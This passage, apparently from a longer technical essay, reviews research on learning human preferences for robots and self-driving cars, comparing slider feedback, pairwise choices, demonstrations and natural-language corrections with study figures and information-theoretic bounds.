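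Some recent systems avoid the problem by having passengers specify their new preferences. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained one driving program that takes weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency as an input, so the car can change style during a drive without retraining. In simulation, the car drove faster on average as the weight on speed rose, and more smoothly as the weight on comfort rose. But the program does not infer the weights, so someone has to provide them.

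*Drive My Way* (2026) separates a person's long-term preferences from short-term instructions to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively. Human evaluators watched clips of the same scene driven under different instructions and judged that the system's driving matched the requested style better than two other systems' driving did. The frustrated passenger can ask the car to drive more aggressively, which is much easier than answering hundreds of hierarchical queries, but the car can't predict the request.

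An algorithm can also look for changes in preferences without specifying a cause. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one that works from observed behaviour instead of comparisons and finds the explanation with the fewest switches between reward functions. This could show when a passenger's mood changed, but not which event would change it next time. A program could in principle use reward dynamics to predict that, if it had enough data to learn the transitions well.

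## What does a slider add, and what do richer answers cost?

The passenger's moods took hundreds of queries to learn, partly because a choice between two options carries little information. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), by Nils Wilde, Bıyık, Dorsa Sadigh and Stephen L. Smith, presents a way to get more information from each comparison. The person watches two trajectories, A and B, and moves a slider towards the one they prefer, further if the preference is stronger.

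### From an inequality to an equality

The slider position ψ runs from −1, a strong preference for B, through 0, no preference, to 1, a strong preference for A. To define "strong", Wilde and colleagues use the maximum reward gap δ, the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories under this person's weights. Without noise, the position is

ψ = (R(A) − R(B)) / (αδ)

unless this falls outside the slider's range, in which case the person pushes the slider to the end. The saturation parameter α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how soon that happens. With α = 1, the person uses the end only for the largest possible gap. With α = 0.7, any gap at least 70% as large is enough.

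Suppose a robot can bring orange juice, milk or nothing, and these three trajectories have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Let the weights be a for juice and b for milk, with a ≥ b ≥ 0. The largest gap is between juice and nothing, so δ = a. If the person chooses juice over milk, the program learns only that a ≥ b. If the person puts the slider halfway towards juice, then a − b = 0.5αδ = 0.5αa, which gives b = 0.5a if α = 1 and b = 0.65a if α = 0.7.

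An answer inside the slider's range therefore gives an equality, but the program also has to learn how this person uses the slider. In this example, one more question is enough. If the person compares milk with nothing, they set the slider to b/(αa), which is 0.5 if α = 1 and 0.93 if α = 0.7. The actual program keeps a joint probability distribution over the weights and α and updates it after each answer.

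A slider pushed all the way to one end gives an inequality, as a choice does, but a tighter one. Pushing it all the way towards juice means that b ≤ (1 − α)a, or b ≤ 0.3a if α = 0.7.

The slider measures strength of preference only relative to the person's own largest gap. Doubling all the weights also doubles δ and leaves every slider position unchanged, so a person who barely cares about drinks and one who cares intensely can give identical answers. The formula also assumes that people know how far apart the best and worst trajectories are, which they can hardly know at the first question.

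Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same questions, the worst-case error is never larger with a slider than with choices. The worst-case error is how far the least accurate weights that fit all the answers fall short of the true weights. The result follows because any weights that satisfy the slider's equality also satisfy the choice's inequality. But it holds only without noise, since a noisy slider position can point away from the true weights.

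For real people, the model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to ψ and rounds the result to the nearest slider position. The researchers used steps of 0.1 in their user studies, which gives 21 positions. They modeled soft choice with a step of 1, which leaves only −1, 0 and 1.

### Half as many questions in simulation

The simulations used a harder version of Driver with ten features. The researchers combined each of 71 random sets of weights with four values of α, for 284 runs per method. Each simulated user answered 20 questions with little noise (σ = 0.1). The program chose questions by information gain, at random, or by maximum regret. The maximum regret rule pairs trajectories that would each be best for some plausible user and very bad for another.

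The text of the paper reports that under information gain, alignment with the true weights rose from .77 with soft choice to .86 with the slider. The appendix has .79 and .90 for the same comparison. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the improvement is about 0.1 either way. These are the appendix figures:

| How the program chose questions | Soft choice, 20 questions | Slider, 10 questions | Slider, 20 questions |
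| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain | .79 | .81 | .90 |
| Maximum regret | .67 | .71 | .75 |
| Random | .63 | .67 | .77 |

Under all three rules, the program learned slightly more about the weights from ten slider answers than from twenty soft choices. The robot's behaviour had much less room to improve. Under information gain, the trajectory that scored best on the weights learned from soft choices already earned 98% of the maximum true reward, and the slider raised this to 100%.

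### Better predictions, similar behaviour

In the user studies, a Fetch robot served a drink. People cared to different degrees about which drink it brought, how fast and how high it moved, which way a pan on the stove was turned, and whether the drink passed over the pan or behind it. Eighteen people took part in the first study and 14 in the second, all online. They answered ten questions in each condition, rated the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5, and answered ten more slider questions that the researchers used as a test.

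| Study | Questions | Answer | Held-out log-likelihood | Rating of behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 people | Random | Soft choice | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 18 people | Random | Slider | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 people | Information gain | Slider | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 14 people | Information gain | Soft choice | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| 14 people | Information gain | Slider | −28.8 | 4.5 |

The slider predicted the test answers far better than soft choice in both studies (p < 0.001), but the ratings did not differ significantly between the two. People also found the slider harder, rating its ease at 3.8 against 4.5 for soft choice in the first study and 3.6 against 4.6 in the second. They did not find it more expressive, which surprised the researchers. Soft choice scored slightly higher on expressiveness in the first study, though not significantly, and the same in the second.

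The test questions were themselves sliders, so a program trained on slider answers could have predicted them better by learning any habits people have in using a slider, without knowing more about what people want. Wilde and colleagues checked this by retraining on the first seven answers in each condition of the first study and testing on three slider questions and three soft choices. The slider still did better (p < 0.05). This makes the habit explanation less likely, but half of the new test questions were still sliders, and the scores combine both kinds. A separate score for the soft choices would have been more convincing.

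Guessing uniformly among the 21 slider positions would score 10 × ln(1/21) ≈ −30.4. The slider with information gain did only slightly better than this, and soft choice did much worse. One possible reason for soft choice's low score is that, in its model, a person answers "about equal" whenever the slider would be less than halfway to either end. A real person with a mild preference may simply pick the option they like, and the program would then tend to overestimate how much they like it. Simulated users follow the rule exactly, so the simulations could not reveal this problem.

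To explain the ratings, the researchers suggest that ten answers in either format were enough to find a good trajectory among the 120 available. Log-likelihood also depends on how well the program compares mediocre trajectories, which doesn't matter if the robot only performs the best one. The researchers conclude that better learning outweighs the small loss in ease. That seems right if the program has to predict people's judgements, but if the robot only has to serve a drink, the studies found that people put in more effort without clearly getting better service.

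### How much can an answer carry?

An answer can carry at most log₂(n) bits of information, where n is the number of possible answers. The last column divides this maximum by the number of trajectories, since the person also has to watch them.

| Format | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Trajectories watched | Maximum bits per trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice between two | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |
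| Soft choice | 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Slider with 21 positions | 21 | 4.4 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Ranking of six | 720 | 9.5 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Hierarchical query with two choices | 4 | 2.0 | 5 | 0.4 |

Noise takes away much of the slider's lead. To set σ for the user studies, Wilde and colleagues ran a pilot with three people and picked the value that best predicted their answers, which was 0.35. In the drinks example with α = 1, a recorded position of 0.5 then fits anything from b = 0.15a to b = 0.85a within one standard deviation. A standard bound from information theory limits what such a slider can carry:

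bits ≤ log₂(1 + 2 / (4.13σ))

At σ = 0.35, the bound for the slider is about 1.25 bits, however many positions it has. Soft choice with the same noise can carry about 1.1 bits. The main simulations used σ = 0.1, which assumes much less noise than the pilot found and raises the slider's bound to about 2.5 bits. When the researchers raised σ to 0.3 in further simulations, the slider still improved alignment, but its advantage in log-likelihood almost disappeared. They suspect that the high estimate of σ means the Gaussian model does not describe people well. If so, a better model could recover some of the lost information.

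Rankings also lose information wherever neighbouring items are nearly equal. In his thesis, Bıyık acknowledges that his models, whatever the answer format, all assume that a person's most likely answer is the one that matches their true reward. But people make consistent mistakes, for example when a choice involves risk, and a finer scale would only record those mistakes more precisely.

Effort is harder to tabulate, since none of these experiments gave people equal time with each format. A designer could extend the stopping rule described earlier to choose between formats. The designer would measure how long people take to answer in each format and decide how many seconds of their time one bit of information justifies. The program would then ask the question with the highest expected information gain after a deduction for answering time. It might use sliders early on, when the extra effort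 is justified, and switch to simple choices later.

Sliders are also hard to extend to more options. For three trajectories, Bıyık suggests the person could pick a point in a triangle with a trajectory at each corner, closer to the ones they like. Beyond three, the interface gets more and more awkward, whereas a ranking just gets longer.

### Starting from a demonstration

A person who can show the robot roughly what to do may save themselves many questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, combine demonstrations with comparisons in a method called DemPref. The program treats a demonstration ξ as a noisy attempt to earn a high reward:

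P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(βR(ξ))

The coefficient β represents how much to trust the demonstration. The researchers set it to 0.02, so even a demonstration with a high reward shifts the weights only slightly. The result replaces the equal probabilities that the comparisons would otherwise start from.

In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons gave weights as accurate as 30 comparisons alone on Driver, 35 on LunarLander and 20 on the Fetch task. These demonstrations were computed from the true weights, so they were better than most people could give. On the Fetch task, though, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one. The researchers attributed this to the demonstrations' lower quality, because the robot is hard to control. Several poor demonstrations can make the program confident in the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

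Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the program can choose better questions after receiving one. The argument is sound for a single question, but their proof for a series assumes that picking the best next question each time also gives a better series, which greedy methods cannot guarantee. The advice is still sensible in practice, since the program would otherwise use early questions to learn things that a demonstration would show at once.

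Some people cannot demonstrate at all. Bıyık's example is a person with paralysis learning to walk in a powered exoskeleton. The wearer can still compare gaits, but a comparison or a slider shows only that one gait is better than another, and both may be painful. In a method called ROIAL, the wearer also labels each gait, for instance as bad, neutral or good. Three labels carry at most 1.6 bits, the same as a soft choice, but the program can use them to avoid bad gaits in later questions.

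All these formats can mislead a robot whose features are incomplete. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then ten comparisons. When DemPref lacked one of the three features that mattered, it got worse with each additional comparison, because it fit the answers using only the two features it had. A slider would probably not help, because more precise answers would still mislead a robot that is missing a feature.

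### Telling the robot what to change

A person can use words to name the feature that matters. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), Zhaojing Yang, Miru Jun and colleagues, including Bıyık, had people watch one trajectory and type a correction such as "move farther from the stove".

To teach the program what such sentences mean, the researchers trained it on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the two differ. The program turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ and each sentence into a list l of the same length, so that l points in the direction of the change from one trajectory's φ to the other's. When a person corrects a trajectory they have watched, the program adds l to that trajectory's φ, and the sum represents an imagined trajectory that follows the correction. The program then learns a reward function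 under which the imagined trajectory scores higher than the one the person watched.

The program also uses what the person left out. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so moving away from the stove was probably the more valuable change. The program therefore learns to rank the imagined trajectory above those that other sentences would have produced, which gives it several comparisons from one sentence.

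Ten people tried both language and comparisons, with 20 questions in each format, on a robot arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. Survey scores averaged 23.9% higher for language, and people rated the behaviour learned from language significantly better over the session (p < 0.05). Nine of the ten found language time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. However, eight found comparisons convenient, and six found language convenient.

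Answering in words took 11.3% less time per question than comparing two trajectories, typing included, which is a modest reduction given that people watched only one trajectory. The program also chose all its questions at random, so comparisons did not get the benefit of active querying. Language feedback also requires work that users never see. The researchers had to collect 321 trajectories and 496 sentences for training, and the system can interpret only feedback about objects in that data.

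A sentence like "move farther from the stove" gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. A slider adds the strength, but it doesn't explain the reason for the preference. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines words with physical corrections to try to capture both the strength and the reason. A driver who steers away from roadworks might want to avoid the cones, change lanes or stay near a puddle. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a large language model picks out the relevant feature, proposes a change to its weight and estimates how confident it is in that change. The program combines the proposed change with the steering correction, and relies more on the steering when the language model's confidence is low.

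In a driving simulator, this reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with physical corrections alone and with simpler ways of adding language. Fifteen participants found the system easier to understand and preferred the way it drove. Unlike Yang and colleagues' system, it needs no training on paired sentences and trajectories. But a word like "far" doesn't specify how much the weight should change, so the language model has to estimate the amount. With a slider, the driver would supply it.
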